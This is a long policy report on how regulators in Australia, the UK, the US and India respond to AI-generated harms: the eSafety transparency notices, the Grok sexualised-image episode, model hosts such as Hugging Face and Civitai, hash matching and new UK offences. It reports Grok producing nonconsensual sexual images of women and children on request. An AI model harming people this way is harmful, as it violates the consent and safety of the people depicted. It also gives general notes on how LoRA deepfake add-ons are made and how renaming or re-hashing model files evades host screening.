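Between 2023 and 2026, X Corp disputed in court whether it had to answer eSafety's questions. On 22 February 2023, eSafety sent Twitter 31 questions about child abuse material, with answers due on 29 March. Two weeks before the deadline, Twitter merged into X Corp. X Corp replied on time but left five items blank and answered many others only in part. eSafety pointed out the gaps in April, and X Corp filled them on 5 May.

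eSafety fined X Corp A$610,500 in October 2023, according to AAP's *X Corp's failed court bid avoids 'concerning precedent'*. X Corp did not pay. It argued that eSafety had addressed the notice to a company that no longer existed, and that sanctions could not pass to another company through a merger. The Federal Court rejected this argument in October 2024. How's *eSafety takes win against X as legal battle continues* reported that eSafety was still suing to make X Corp pay. X Corp appealed and lost on every ground, according to eSafety's *Full Federal Court rejects X Corp. appeal*. Digital Policy Alert dates that ruling to 31 July 2025.

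X Corp then admitted the breach and agreed with eSafety on a penalty of A$650,000, up from the original A$610,500. Justice Wheelahan approved the penalty in the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* (2026), dated 21 May, and ordered X Corp to pay a further A$100,000 towards eSafety's costs in three related cases. He noted that this was X Corp's first such notice and that answering it had taken considerable work. He still thought a company of that size should pay close to the maximum, so that the penalty would not be "simply a cost of doing business".

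The parties agreed, and the judge accepted, that the maximum penalty for X Corp's whole breach was A$687,500. The breach lasted more than five weeks, so if that maximum had applied to each day, the penalty could have exceeded A$25 million. The A$825,000 a day that eSafety quoted to the companion companies is the same statutory maximum, calculated with a more recent value of the penalty unit, the amount in which Australian law expresses fines. A company that refuses outright may still face daily penalties, but this case does not show that it would.

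eSafety did establish that a company cannot merge its way out of a notice. It also had its missing answers within weeks, long before the litigation ended. Another weakness in the power never came to a test. A company must answer only "to the extent that the person is capable of doing so", and the judge observed that X Corp could have argued about this at length. An AI company that keeps few records might rely on the same words.

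### What about Google, OpenAI and xAI?

eSafety's own research suggests that the four companion services are a small part of the subject. In its survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, 79% had used an AI assistant or companion at some point, but only 8% had used a companion. Character.AI had reached 5% of children and Nomi 0.3%. Just over half of the children who had used either kind of product had done so for what eSafety called companion-type purposes, and 20% had asked for advice about their mental health. Most of those conversations must have taken place with general-purpose assistants.

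Google disclosed a little about its assistant, Gemini, in reply to an eSafety notice that was mainly about terrorism. Reuters reported in March 2025 that, between April 2023 and February 2024, Google received 258 user reports of suspected AI-generated terrorist or extremist material made with Gemini and 86 of suspected AI-generated child abuse material. The reports came from around the world, and Google had not confirmed them as breaches. Google also said it used hash-matching, which compares files with a database of known material, to find child abuse images made with Gemini, but did not use it for extremist material.

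Comparing Character.AI's 1,527 confirmed reports in three months with Google's 86 unconfirmed ones in eleven proves very little. Google's period began when its chatbot was new and still called Bard, and neither company's figures include the number of conversations. People may also report an offensive character more readily than a bad answer from an assistant. To compare the two services, eSafety would need rates from the same period, with the same definition of a confirmed breach.

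As of March 2026, the AI section of eSafety's published responses contained only the four-company report, with no entry for OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. eSafety can send a notice without publishing the result, so it may have questioned them in private. But the public had no equivalent of the companion findings for ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, which is a large omission given how children in the survey were using AI. The same questions would suit those products well, since Inman Grant has said that the line between homework assistants and companions is starting to blur.

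### Answers that nobody tested

eSafety did not run technical tests or independent research to check what the four companies told it. Providing false information to an Australian government body can be a crime, which gives companies a reason to be careful, but a truthful answer can still be uninformative. Chai could truthfully say that it used a "family friendly score" to reduce pornographic replies. Whether the score worked is a separate question.

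eSafety did try to find out. It asked for the error rate of each safety tool, and for a confidence score, meaning the tool's own estimate of how likely it was to be right. Chub AI had neither. Nomi had once recorded them for some tools and had stopped. Chai rated its tools' error rates as high, medium or low, and Character.AI said its methods did not produce such figures, though it did measure accuracy in other ways. The published findings accordingly list which models had filters and do not comment on how well any filter performed.

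A company's admission of poor practice is stronger evidence than its claim of good practice. Nomi and Chub AI said that they employed no dedicated safety staff, and Chub AI said that it had no checks on replies. These admissions are probably accurate, because the companies had nothing to gain by inventing them. Chai told eSafety that when its classifier detected talk of self-harm, a replacement model gave the user "resources and de-escalation", but eSafety found that Chai did not direct such users to help. Chai and eSafety may have meant different things by "help", and a few test conversations would probably have settled the matter.

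Summaries can also introduce errors. According to the main text of the findings, 17% of Nomi's models lacked checks for self-harm in their replies, but a chart description in the same document gives the share as 83%. For pornography, the main text gives 33% and the chart description 67%. Someone appears to have swapped the figures for models with and without checks, but a reader who has only the summary cannot tell which version is right.

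Some answers can reasonably be kept confidential. Justice Wheelahan sealed X Corp's replies because they described how it detected child abuse material, and offenders could have used them to avoid detection. That reasoning supports withholding the details of a filter, but it is much less persuasive for withholding the name of the company that trained an AI companion's model.

The answers were also old by the time eSafety published them. They covered a period that ended in September 2025, and the findings appeared in March 2026. By then Chub AI was no longer available in Australia and Character.AI had closed its chat to minors, so the findings described two products that Australian children could no longer use in that form.

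### From questions to inspection

In November 2026, Inman Grant called for regulators to have the technical skills and legal powers to examine platforms and AI systems independently. She argued that company policies and assurances are not enough to establish whether safeguards work, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*. eSafety's experience with the four companion companies supports her argument. All four answered its detailed questions, but eSafety still could not say how often any of their filters failed.

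Australia's new Digital Duty of Care law would give her some of what she wants, if the final text follows the September draft. The draft replaces the Expectations and their notices with a new reporting system. Under the bill published by the Department of Infrastructure, eSafety could require a company to report how effective its safety measures are and how it performs against a benchmark that eSafety specifies. Companies would then find it harder to answer a question about error rates with "medium". The maximum penalty for not complying would be 6,000 penalty units, or roughly A$10.9 million based on Mallesons' valuation of 60,000 units at about A$109 million. That is far more than X Corp faced.

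eSafety could also publish whole reports, apart from personal and confidential information. It would not necessarily get them faster. Each report would have to cover at least six months, twice the period in the companion notices, and the company would have at least 28 days to write it. The company would still run the benchmark itself.

The draft's most useful addition for investigating chatbots may be undercover accounts, which eSafety staff and approved researchers could use under false identities. An investigator could pose as a thirteen-year-old, ask a companion chatbot about self-harm and record the reply without relying on the company. Researchers could also gain access to company data. The EU already requires independent audits and researcher access for its largest platforms, and Ofcom's power to watch a test remotely is even closer to inspection.

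A regulator can use an undercover account to show that a chatbot is capable of giving a child a dangerous answer. To find out how many children received one last month, or whether the company had switched off a filter the week before, the regulator would also need access to the company's private logs and its filters, and staff who knew how to test them.

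## What can be removed when the source of harmful content is a model?

An online safety regulator can often get a particular image taken down within a day or two, and it can sometimes get a model taken off a site. Neither step stops people who already have the model from making more images. That is one reason the UK has also made it a crime to make or supply certain AI tools.

### How a removal notice works

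A removal notice is a legally binding order to take down identified material within a set time. Australia uses one version for intimate images shared without consent. According to eSafety's *Image-Based Abuse Scheme Regulatory Guidance* (2025), deepfakes count as intimate images, and eSafety can issue a notice if all of the following are true:

1. Someone has posted the image on a social network, messaging service or website.
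2. The person shown did not consent and someone has made a valid complaint, or the person consented earlier but now objects.
3. No exemption applies, such as use in court or for a genuine medical purpose.
4. eSafety can identify the image precisely enough for the recipient to find it, for example by its web address or a screenshot.

A removal notice can go to the user who posted the image, the service that carries it or the company that hosts it. The recipient normally has 24 hours to take all reasonable steps to remove the image. The maximum penalty for a company is A$825,000, the same as for an unanswered transparency notice.

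In the worked example, the woman could complain about the fake picture, and eSafety could order the social network to delete it. eSafety can also order a person who has shared or threatened to share an intimate image to delete it from their devices. It gave only 14 such directions between January 2022 and December 2025, and the power does not extend to the software that made the images.

A second kind of notice covers class 1 material that Australians can access. eSafety can decide that material is class 1, but it has relied more on the Classification Board since a legal challenge from X Corp, according to its *Key Issues Brief* (2026) for a Senate hearing. The Board can take up to five business days over a priority application and offers no service outside office hours. The 24-hour deadline may therefore begin a week after the material appeared.

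eSafety rarely uses formal notices for intimate images. Figures that eSafety (2026) released under freedom of information law show 22 of them from January 2022 to December 2025, against 10,237 informal notifications. The regulator prefers to ask first because companies usually respond faster that way. In the second half of 2025, 75% of its informal notifications led to removal, although the companies had no legal duty to act on them.

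The failures were mostly on pornography sites, especially those that publish leaked or hacked images. Many had no contact details, hid where they were hosted or ran automatically with no human moderator. A formal notice may not work any better on these sites. After the Bondi Beach shooting in December 2025, eSafety sent notices about illegal footage to X and to a fringe site called Watch People Die. X blocked the footage in Australia, but it was still available on the fringe site when eSafety wrote its brief.

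### One Grok image

Sexualised images generated by Grok flooded X in January 2026 and put this system under pressure. On 9 January, eSafety said it would use its powers, "including removal notices", where images met the legal thresholds. It added that the number of reports was still small.

Between 2 and 6 January, eSafety received three complaints about intimate images involving Grok. Two of the images were no longer accessible when an officer checked, although the complainants had kept screenshots showing the prompts. The third was still online, even though X had suspended the account involved in making it. eSafety alerted X informally, and the image came down.

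Another 18 complaints about Grok, received between late November and mid-January, went to the team that handles illegal material. None of the images the team could examine met the class 1 threshold. eSafety therefore issued no removal notices over the complaints about possible child exploitation that it had assessed by 7 January, The Guardian reported in *Grok's Deepfake Images That 'Digitally Undress' Women Investigated* (2026). About a week later, Inman Grant said eSafety was removing non-consensual images of adults, according to Rintoul's *Australia's internet regulator launches second probe into X*. eSafety's brief describes only one such removal, but its count of adult complaints stops at 6 January, so there may have been others.

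These numbers are a poor guide to how many images Grok made. Many women would not have known that a picture existed, or that an Australian regulator could help. Some of the pictures may also have fallen outside the law. Many showed women in bikinis, and an image is "intimate" only if it shows certain body parts or private activity in circumstances where the person would reasonably expect privacy. According to eSafety's guidance, a topless bather at a public beach probably would not have that expectation. A fake picture of a colleague in a bikini on a beach could therefore be humiliating without being legally "intimate".

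In a letter to X on 8 January, eSafety (2026) described a similar problem with child exploitation material that users posted there. X removed the items that eSafety reported, but eSafety kept finding more. It said it had not found such material as readily accessible on any other mainstream service. When Ofcom asked the same week whether X was removing images quickly, eSafety replied that X responded to notices. eSafety was concerned about whether X was doing enough to detect the material and prevent more of it.

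X eventually changed the tool, announcing measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and xAI put image generation behind a paywall. If the editing restrictions work, they affect every later request, while a removal notice affects one picture. eSafety opened an investigation into xAI under the 2024 standard. That standard can require changes of this kind, but not for the purpose of stopping the systematic production of intimate images of adults.

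### Faster takedown in the UK, the US and India

Other governments have mostly responded to intimate deepfakes by setting deadlines for platforms. In the UK, the Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026. It requires user-to-user services to take down an intimate image within 48 hours of a report, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026). Search services must stop showing it within the same time. A company that then refuses an Ofcom order to comply commits a crime. The UK system differs from Australia's because the 48 hours start when the platform receives the report, without a decision by the regulator.

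The Act also lets ministers appoint "trusted flaggers", whose reports should help companies decide whether an image qualifies. Ministers can also set up a register of known intimate images that companies must block. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

In the US, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including realistic fakes. It gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for removal requests. The Federal Trade Commission now enforces that duty. The takedown rules apply to sites and apps that mainly carry their users' content, so they probably don't cover a nudify service that returns a picture only to the person who asked for it.

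India has the shortest deadlines. Amended rules that took effect on 20 February 2026 cut the time for obeying a court or government order from 36 hours to three, and the time for acting on a complaint about an intimate image from 24 hours to two. The rules also require services that let users create synthetic content to label it and to use technical measures against unlawful output. These requirements apply to the AI service provider as well as the platform.

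| | What starts the clock | Time to remove an intimate image | Duty concerning further images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | A notice from eSafety | 24 hours | None in the notice itself |
| UK | A report to the service | 48 hours | Prevent re-upload |
| US | A valid request from the person shown or their representative | 48 hours | Make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies |
| India | A complaint from the person shown or their representative | 2 hours | Generation tools must use measures against unlawful output |

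The UK duty to prevent re-upload comes from MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026).

A short deadline matters to the person in the picture because a fake that stays up over a weekend can reach everyone in her office. But a platform with two hours to act can hardly check whether a complaint is genuine, so its safest course is to delete whatever people report. That makes false complaints an easy way to suppress lawful pictures. Even a short deadline also starts only after someone has found the image.

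### What hash matching can find

To stop an image from coming back, platforms use hash matching. Software reduces the image to a short string of numbers, called a hash, that identifies it. When a user uploads a file, the platform computes its hash and compares it with a database of hashes from known illegal images. If it finds a match, the platform can block the file without anyone looking at it.

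The simplest kind of hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so a cropped copy of a picture would no longer match the original. Platforms therefore also use perceptual hashes, which describe the overall pattern of light and dark. Two versions of the same photograph produce similar hashes even if someone has resized or compressed one of them. The platform sets how similar two hashes must be to count as a match, and if the threshold is too loose, innocent pictures also match.

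Hash matching works well against old material that people share repeatedly, and regulators are extending its use. On 16 November 2026 the UK government announced new Ofcom rules requiring pornography sites to use it to detect CSAM (DCMS, *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites*, 2026). Other platforms must also use it to find terrorist material.

But every entry in the database comes from an image that somebody has already found. A generative model starts each picture from random noise, so the same prompt can give a different pose, background and face each time. Because the new picture is not an edited copy of the last one, even a perceptual hash will usually fail to connect them. If the man in the worked example makes fifty pictures of his colleague and she reports one, the platform can block that one wherever it reappears, but the other forty-nine have no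 entry in the database.

Platforms can also use classifiers, which are models trained to recognise a type of content rather than a particular file. Ofcom's November rules require large platforms to detect CSAM that nobody has seen or fingerprinted before, but only in publicly shared content (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). If Parliament approves the rules, they will take effect in February 2027. Ofcom dropped a plan to require automatic detection of fraud because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools that detect CSAM images.

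Classifiers are less useful for fake sexual images of adults than for those of children. A sexual image of a child is illegal whatever the circumstances, so a classifier only has to recognise what the image shows. The legality of a nude image of an adult depends on whether that person agreed to it, which a classifier cannot determine from the image. This is a problem for pornography sites in particular, because sites that ban all nudity can remove the image without checking consent.

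### Hugging Face changes its terms

Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, many of them for narrow tasks such as translation, according to eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide for the public. Visitors can try some models in a web browser without installing anything.

In November 2025, eSafety reported that Australians had downloaded models from hosts such as Hugging Face and used them to make child sexual exploitation material. Some of it depicted real children, including survivors of earlier abuse. Hugging Face also hosted nudify models of the kind that had harmed Australian school students. eSafety raised its concerns under the 2024 standard, and Hugging Face changed its terms of service.

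Hugging Face's terms now require everyone who uploads a model to take the precautions against child exploitation and pro-terror material that the standard requires. Hugging Face must enforce these terms if it learns of a breach, whether from a user report or its own safety work.

Private terms thus extend Australian law to people who would otherwise be hard to reach. An uploader in Brazil may never have heard of eSafety, but he has a contract with Hugging Face, and the company can close his account. The terms also cover the uploader's choices before release, such as whether he removed abuse images from the training data or tested what the model produces.

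The arrangement depends heavily on what the host knows. Hugging Face has no duty under the standard to scan every model for illegal capabilities, and it would struggle to do so. A model file is a long list of numbers, so opening it doesn't reveal what it can produce, as opening a photograph reveals its content. Someone has to run the model or rely on clues such as its name, description and sample pictures. An uploader can remove most of those clues by calling the file "portrait-v2" and leaving out the samples.

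Like the standard, the new terms protect adults less than children. They cover a tool made to undress women only if someone could also use it on children, which will often be true in practice. eSafety could therefore act against many nudify models, but it would need evidence about children to do so.

eSafety's brief from January 2026 lists the new terms as one of its enforcement results. It also names AI models that can create child exploitation material as a priority for its enforcement team, which had seven formal investigations open across all industries at the time. Neither the brief nor the earlier announcement gives the number of models Hugging Face removed under the terms, or of uploaders it banned. The change is therefore good evidence that a large host will rewrite its rules for a regulator in a fairly small market, but it does not yet show that fewer harmful models are available.

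### 35,000 deepfake models

*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute, provides the best count of such models. The researchers examined the public descriptions of models on Hugging Face and Civitai, a host that specialises in image generation. They identified almost 35,000 downloadable variants made to depict particular real people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded these almost 15 million times since November 2022. About 96% of the models depicted women, from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

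The 15 million downloads do not equal 15 million victims or abusers, because one person may download dozens of models and some users will have wanted an ordinary portrait of a film star. But many of the descriptions indicated that the model was meant for sexual images. A count based on descriptions misses models whose makers concealed their purpose and models shared outside the two sites.

Most of the variants are small add-ons to a general image model. Their makers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of extra parameters, in this case on pictures of one person. As few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer can be enough. The developer of the general model may have had no contact with the add-on's maker and may not know that the add-on exists.

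Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. In July it blocked users in the UK, citing the burden of complying with the Online Safety Act. The block made the site's models harder to find from Britain, but people there could still reach the site with a VPN, and files they had already downloaded kept working.

The ban on models of real people had a larger effect on the site's own catalogue. But that July, the news site 404 Media reported that users had saved more than 5,000 of the models and uploaded them to another host, Hugging Face. Similarly, in August 2024 the AI company Runway had deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular general-purpose image generator, but other users had copies and kept it available.

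The main enforcement problem with open-weight models is that developers cannot control downloaded copies. A company that runs its model as a service can add a filter for every user within a day. But a downloaded model runs without contacting its developer, and whoever has it can remove any safeguard. Deleting the listing prevents future downloads from that page but does not affect existing copies, and nobody knows how many there are or who has them.

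### What a host can still do

Removing a listing can still be worthwhile. Many people who would download a nudify model from the first page of search results will not spend an evening looking for it on an obscure forum. A host also has several ways to make misuse harder without deleting a model:

- It can restrict access to risky models, by making users log in, identify themselves and accept conditions before they download. This deters casual misuse and leaves a record for the police, but one approved user can pass the file to everyone else.
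- It can screen uploads. Names, tags and sample images will expose many of the models that people advertise openly. A host can also hash the model files themselves and block exact copies of those it has banned. Merging the file with another model, or saving it in a different format, changes the hash.
- It can remove risky models from its own search results and recommendations, so that people find them only if they already have the address.
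- It can stop uploaders from earning money. Civitai's experience suggests that payment companies can bring about a change faster than a regulator, though they make such decisions with much less public scrutiny.

Regulators have some power over the companies that lead users to harmful material. eSafety can order a search engine to delete a link to class 1 material, but its *Online Content Scheme Regulatory Guidance* (2025) requires it to show first that such links were available at least twice in the past year and that somebody ignored a removal notice. It had issued 15 of these orders by the end of 2025. The orders are also a poor fit for models, because a court might well treat a link to a model file that can make class 1 material differently from a link to the material itself.

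eSafety has a similar power over app stores, with similar conditions, and had not used it by the end of 2025. It has had more success by writing to the companies. Apple and Google removed Ome.TV, a random video chat app, after eSafety told them that the app had broken Australian law. According to Inman Grant, Apple later removed or issued warnings to more than 100 similar apps. She said in February 2026 that eSafety would also remind app stores of their duties concerning nudify apps. Australia's new duty of care bill includes a power to order the removal of nudify apps, which would give those reminders more force.

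App stores are easier to influence than model hosts because Apple and Google control most of the market and review each app. A nudify app also usually depends on a service, and if the provider shuts that service down, the app stops working on every phone, whereas a model on a home computer keeps working.

### Making the tool itself illegal

Criminal law can apply to people who make or supply harmful tools, whether or not anyone has found an image. The UK's Crime and Policing Act makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an image generator that makes child sexual abuse images or "purported intimate images", meaning pictures that appear to be intimate images of a real person. Companies as well as individuals can commit these offences.

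The offence on child abuse image generators closes a gap in British law, which already banned the images but let people own and share models optimised to produce them. Police who found only the model on a suspect's computer could not charge the suspect for having it. Possessing the model is now a crime, and deleting its listing no longer protects the person who uploaded it.

Whether a general-purpose model is illegal depends on how the law defines a child abuse image generator. Osborne Clarke summarises the definition as a thing "made or adapted for use" in creating such images or helping to create them. That plainly covers a model fine-tuned on abuse photographs. It very probably does not cover a general image model that an offender can misuse, since nobody made it for that purpose, even if its developer knows that misuse is possible. If the law treated every model with the capability as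 an abuse generator, it would make criminals of most people who own image software.

Add-ons are harder to classify. Suppose someone trains a LoRA add-on on a child's ordinary school photographs and publishes it. On its own it reproduces the child's face, but combined with a model that makes pornography, it can produce abuse images of that child. A prosecutor would have to show that its maker intended this combination, perhaps from messages or sample images. The words "facilitate the creation of" help the prosecutor, because the add-on need not produce the illegal image by itself.

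The offence on intimate images may be broader. Osborne Clarke describes the generator as a program, service or "information in electronic form" used to create such images or facilitate their creation. The quoted phrase is wide enough to cover model weights. Read literally, "used to create" could also cover an ordinary photo editor that somebody misused, but that is very unlikely to be the intention, since the offence is aimed at nudification tools. An app that advertises undressing is an obvious target. It is harder to say whether the offence covers a general assistant with weak filters, such as Grok in January 2026, which people used to create nudified images although its developer did not market it for that purpose.

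The offences are likely to work best against businesses that operate openly. The nudify provider that withdrew from Australia after eSafety's warning was based in the UK, where police could investigate such a company directly. An anonymous uploader abroad faces much less risk of prosecution, and a model host's risk is somewhere in between. A host that keeps a model online after learning that someone built it to make abuse images will struggle to argue that it is not supplying the model.

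### How can anyone test for this legally?

The obvious way to test whether a model can make CSAM is to ask it for some. If the model complies, the tester has created an illegal image, even if their intentions were good. Developers have therefore relied on indirect checks. They can search the training data for known abuse images, or test separately whether a model can depict children and whether it can produce sexual content. A model that can do both may be able to combine them, but testing them separately does not show whether it can.

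In November 2025 the UK government announced an amendment to the crime bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce CSAM, intimate images without consent or extreme pornography. Authorised testers could examine a model before release without breaking the law. The scheme is voluntary, so a developer can choose not to find out what its model can produce.

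Such testing is most valuable for open-weight models, because the developer has to find any weakness before publishing the file. The developer of a hosted assistant can still fix a weakness for everyone after launch.

Model hosts may also need authorisation to test models. A host that receives a suspicious model may have to run it to learn whether it breaks the rules, and could create an illegal image by doing so. The government's announcement was about developers and child protection organisations, and a site that mainly distributes other people's models does not clearly belong to either group. Without authorisation, the host would have to judge the model by its description or pass it to someone who is allowed to test it.

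## Why could the UK regulator investigate X but not xAI, and what has Parliament changed?

Ofcom could investigate X over the sexual images that people made with Grok in January 2026 because the images appeared on X, where other users could see them. The Online Safety Act did not require xAI to prevent somebody from making the same images in its standalone Grok service, because no other user was involved. Elon Musk controls both companies, and xAI developed the model behind both the standalone service and Grok on X. Parliament has since given ministers a power to close the gap in the Act, but they do not appear to have used it yet.

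### Three ways into the Act

The *Online Safety Act 2023* applies to user-to-user services, search services and publishers of pornography. Part 3 gives user-to-user and search services a long list of duties, including assessing and reducing the risk of illegal content and giving users a way to complain. Ofcom's 2024 letter also pointed companies to measures in its draft codes, such as naming a person accountable for compliance and ensuring that moderation teams have enough staff and training. Publishers of pornography come under Part 5, where the main duty is to keep children out. Part 5 covers images, video and audio but not text. A chatbot that writes sexual role-play for a thirteen-year-old can therefore fall outside the Act if it has no pictures, no web search and no way to share the conversation.

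The duties in Part 3 apply to particular content, so they may also cover some of a chatbot's functions but not others. When a chatbot searches the web, its answer counts as search content, and the provider must deal with illegal material in it. An image that the same chatbot makes from a written prompt is not search content. The table applies the rules to a chatbot that can search, converse and make images.

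| What the chatbot produces | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A fake nude image that it posts in a thread on a social network | Yes, because other users can see it |
| The same image in a private session | Only the duty to keep children from pornography, if the image is pornographic |
| The private image, once the user posts it on a social network | Yes, but the duty falls on the social network |
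| An answer drawn from a live web search | Yes, as search content |
| A sexual conversation in text, without a search | No |
| Dieting advice for a child, without a search | No |

### Grok on X

In late December 2025, X users began replying to photographs of women and asking Grok to undress them. The Grok account posted the edited picture in the same thread, where the woman and anyone following the conversation could see it. Some of the pictures showed children.

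X first responded publicly at the start of January, when its Safety account warned users that "anyone using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), which relayed BBC reporting. X thus treated the matter as misconduct by users, although it had itself put the tool under every photograph on the site.

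The most widely quoted estimate of scale came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group and longstanding critic of X. It counted the sexualised images in a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million that Grok had posted on X over eleven days. Scaling up, it estimated that Grok had posted about three million sexualised images, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The sample is large enough for the total to be reliable on the group's own definition, but that definition included people in swimwear and underwear. Many of the three million would not have been illegal in the UK, and the group did not establish how many showed real people who had not consented. The figure for children is less reliable because it rests on about a hundred pictures in the sample and on judging age from appearance.

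X restricted the tool in stages, first with the paywall and then, in mid-January, with the limits on editing pictures of real people. In its statement of 3 February, Ofcom wrote that X "has said" it took these measures, but did not confirm that they worked. The announcement about editing concerned the Grok account on X, which was a separate product from the standalone service.

### What Ofcom is investigating

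Ofcom wrote to X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. It sent legally binding requests for information the following week. Ofcom's public case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), names the company that provides X and lists its suspected failures, which concerned both illegal content and the protection of children.

Ofcom has to show that X's risk assessment was not "suitable and sufficient", or that its systems for preventing and removing illegal content were inadequate. It does not have to show that X is responsible for each image. The Act also requires a further risk assessment before a company makes a significant change to its service. Adding an image editor that any user can call up under a stranger's photograph looks like such a change. Whether X wrote a risk assessment before the launch, and what it contained, may therefore matter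 more to the case than the number of images.

Sharing an intimate image of an adult without consent was already a crime in January, but creating one became a crime only on 6 February. For the January images of adults, Ofcom will therefore probably have to rely on Grok having posted them where others could see them. Images of child abuse do not raise this difficulty, because possessing them was already illegal.

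If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, it can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from a site, or broadband providers to block it. The court may make such an order only if it is a proportionate way to prevent significant harm in the UK. X changed the tool early in the case, so a fine seems much more likely than a block.

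### Why xAI was out of reach

When Ofcom opened the case, it also considered whether to investigate xAI as the provider of standalone Grok. On 3 February it announced that it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images" by that service. This follows from the rules in the table above. An image that Grok makes for one person in private is not user-generated content under the Act, because no user shares it with another. It is not search content either, because the model makes it without searching the internet. Only Part 5 applies, and it requires the provider to stop children from seeing pornography but not to stop adults from making illegal images.

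Ofcom was still examining whether to investigate xAI's age checks under Part 5, which could lead to a large fine. It also continued to demand answers from the company about its risks.

UK data protection law covered more of the problem than the Online Safety Act did. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, opened an investigation into both X and xAI on the same day as Ofcom's statement. It is examining how the companies developed and deployed Grok, including whether they used personal data lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful images. The ICO could therefore question xAI about its work before release, where the Online Safety Act imposes no duties. However, data protection law applies only to personal data, which a wholly invented person does not have.

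### Nine months later

On 14 October 2026 Ofcom narrowed its investigation into X. It had found that accounts that had not completed an age check could, in certain circumstances, still see pornography that X was supposed to have age-gated. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it immediately after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then dropped the duties on protecting children from harmful content from the investigation. It made no findings on those duties and kept the option to return to them.

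The decision has some merit, because the fault is gone and the rest of the case, on illegal content, covers the intimate images and child abuse images that caused the original alarm. But X avoided any finding on whether it had broken the law. A company that expects this outcome has less reason to look for such faults before a regulator does.

By 2 December, nearly eleven months after opening its investigation into X, Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision, which would set out its evidence and give X a chance to reply. Ofcom had warned in February that such cases typically take months. In October it said it aimed to publish another update by the end of the year, but none had appeared on the case page by 2 December. The European Commission opened its own case about Grok on 26 January, under a different law.

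### Section 216A: a power to extend the Act

The first legislative proposals placed criminal responsibility on the individuals who make the images and were not originally going to make the AI models illegal (Lewis Silkin, *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks*, 2026). On 15 February, the UK government (2026) announced an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let it require chatbots outside the Act to protect their users from illegal content.

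The result is section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), which inserts a new section 216A into the Online Safety Act. It has been in force since the bill became law on 29 April. It does not itself impose any duty on a chatbot provider. It allows the Secretary of State to amend "any provision" of the Online Safety Act by regulation in order to reduce the risk of harm from two things:

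- illegal AI-generated content
- the use of AI services to commit or facilitate a "priority offence", one of the crimes that the Act singles out for special attention

An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, even if that is only a small part of the service. Ministers could give providers of these services the same or similar duties on illegal content as social networks and search engines have now. They could require providers to report child abuse material, pay Ofcom's fees and answer Ofcom's questions, and they could let Ofcom write a code of practice for providers and fine them. They could also exempt some kinds of service, or set a threshold below which the duties do not apply.

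If ministers used the power in the most obvious way, the provider of standalone Grok would have to assess the risk that its users would make illegal images, take proportionate measures to prevent this, and show Ofcom its assessment on request. It would no longer matter whether another user could see the images. Regulations could also cover providers abroad, but only if they met the test of links with the UK that already applies to foreign social networks and search engines.

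The definition applies differently to the four parties. It plainly covers AI service providers, and it seems to cover a model host that lets visitors try models in the browser, since part of that site generates content. A site that only offers files for download generates no content, so a developer that publishes weights and runs no service is not providing an AI service. A frontier developer that sells access to its model over the internet is probably providing one. Regulations would then have to specify whether the duties fall on the developer, on the business that built an app with the model, or on both.

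Ministers might try to go further by arguing that a duty to test open-weight models before release would reduce the risk from illegal AI-generated content. The section's opening words allow any amendment connected with that purpose, and the duties on AI services are only examples of what regulations may include. But the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), written to justify the clause to Parliament, gives a narrower account. It describes duties on AI services that match or resemble the existing ones and calls the power "appropriately constrained and predictable". Regulations aimed at developers who run no service would fit that description badly and would invite a legal challenge.

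### Section 214A: keeping children out

The other new power concerns children and is not limited to illegal content. The *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* (2026) inserts section 214A, which lets ministers require providers to prevent or restrict children's access to a service or to a particular feature of it. The purpose must be to protect children from a risk of harm. Ministers choose which services and ages the rules cover and can, for example, limit children's daily use or block their access at night.

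The government will first use this power to ban social media for under-16s. It has also promised rules on chatbots. According to CMS (2026), a law firm, Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said in June that the UK would be the first country to bar under-18s from chatbots that primarily offer sexual or romantic role-play. Other chat apps would have to restrict "intimate functionalities".

The plan in DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the technology department's July response to its consultation, describes the June commitment only in terms of sexual content. Under-18s would lose access to chatbots that primarily offer sexualised content, and other chatbots could not offer them features for sexually explicit conversation or role-play. A chatbot that plays a boyfriend without mentioning sex would fit Kendall's description but perhaps not this one. In the same document, the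 department also promises further action on chatbots, so the final rules may be wider.

Even the narrower version would require age checks for text-only sexual chatbots, which Part 5 does not cover. Many adults would therefore have to prove their age to use them.

### Have ministers used the powers?

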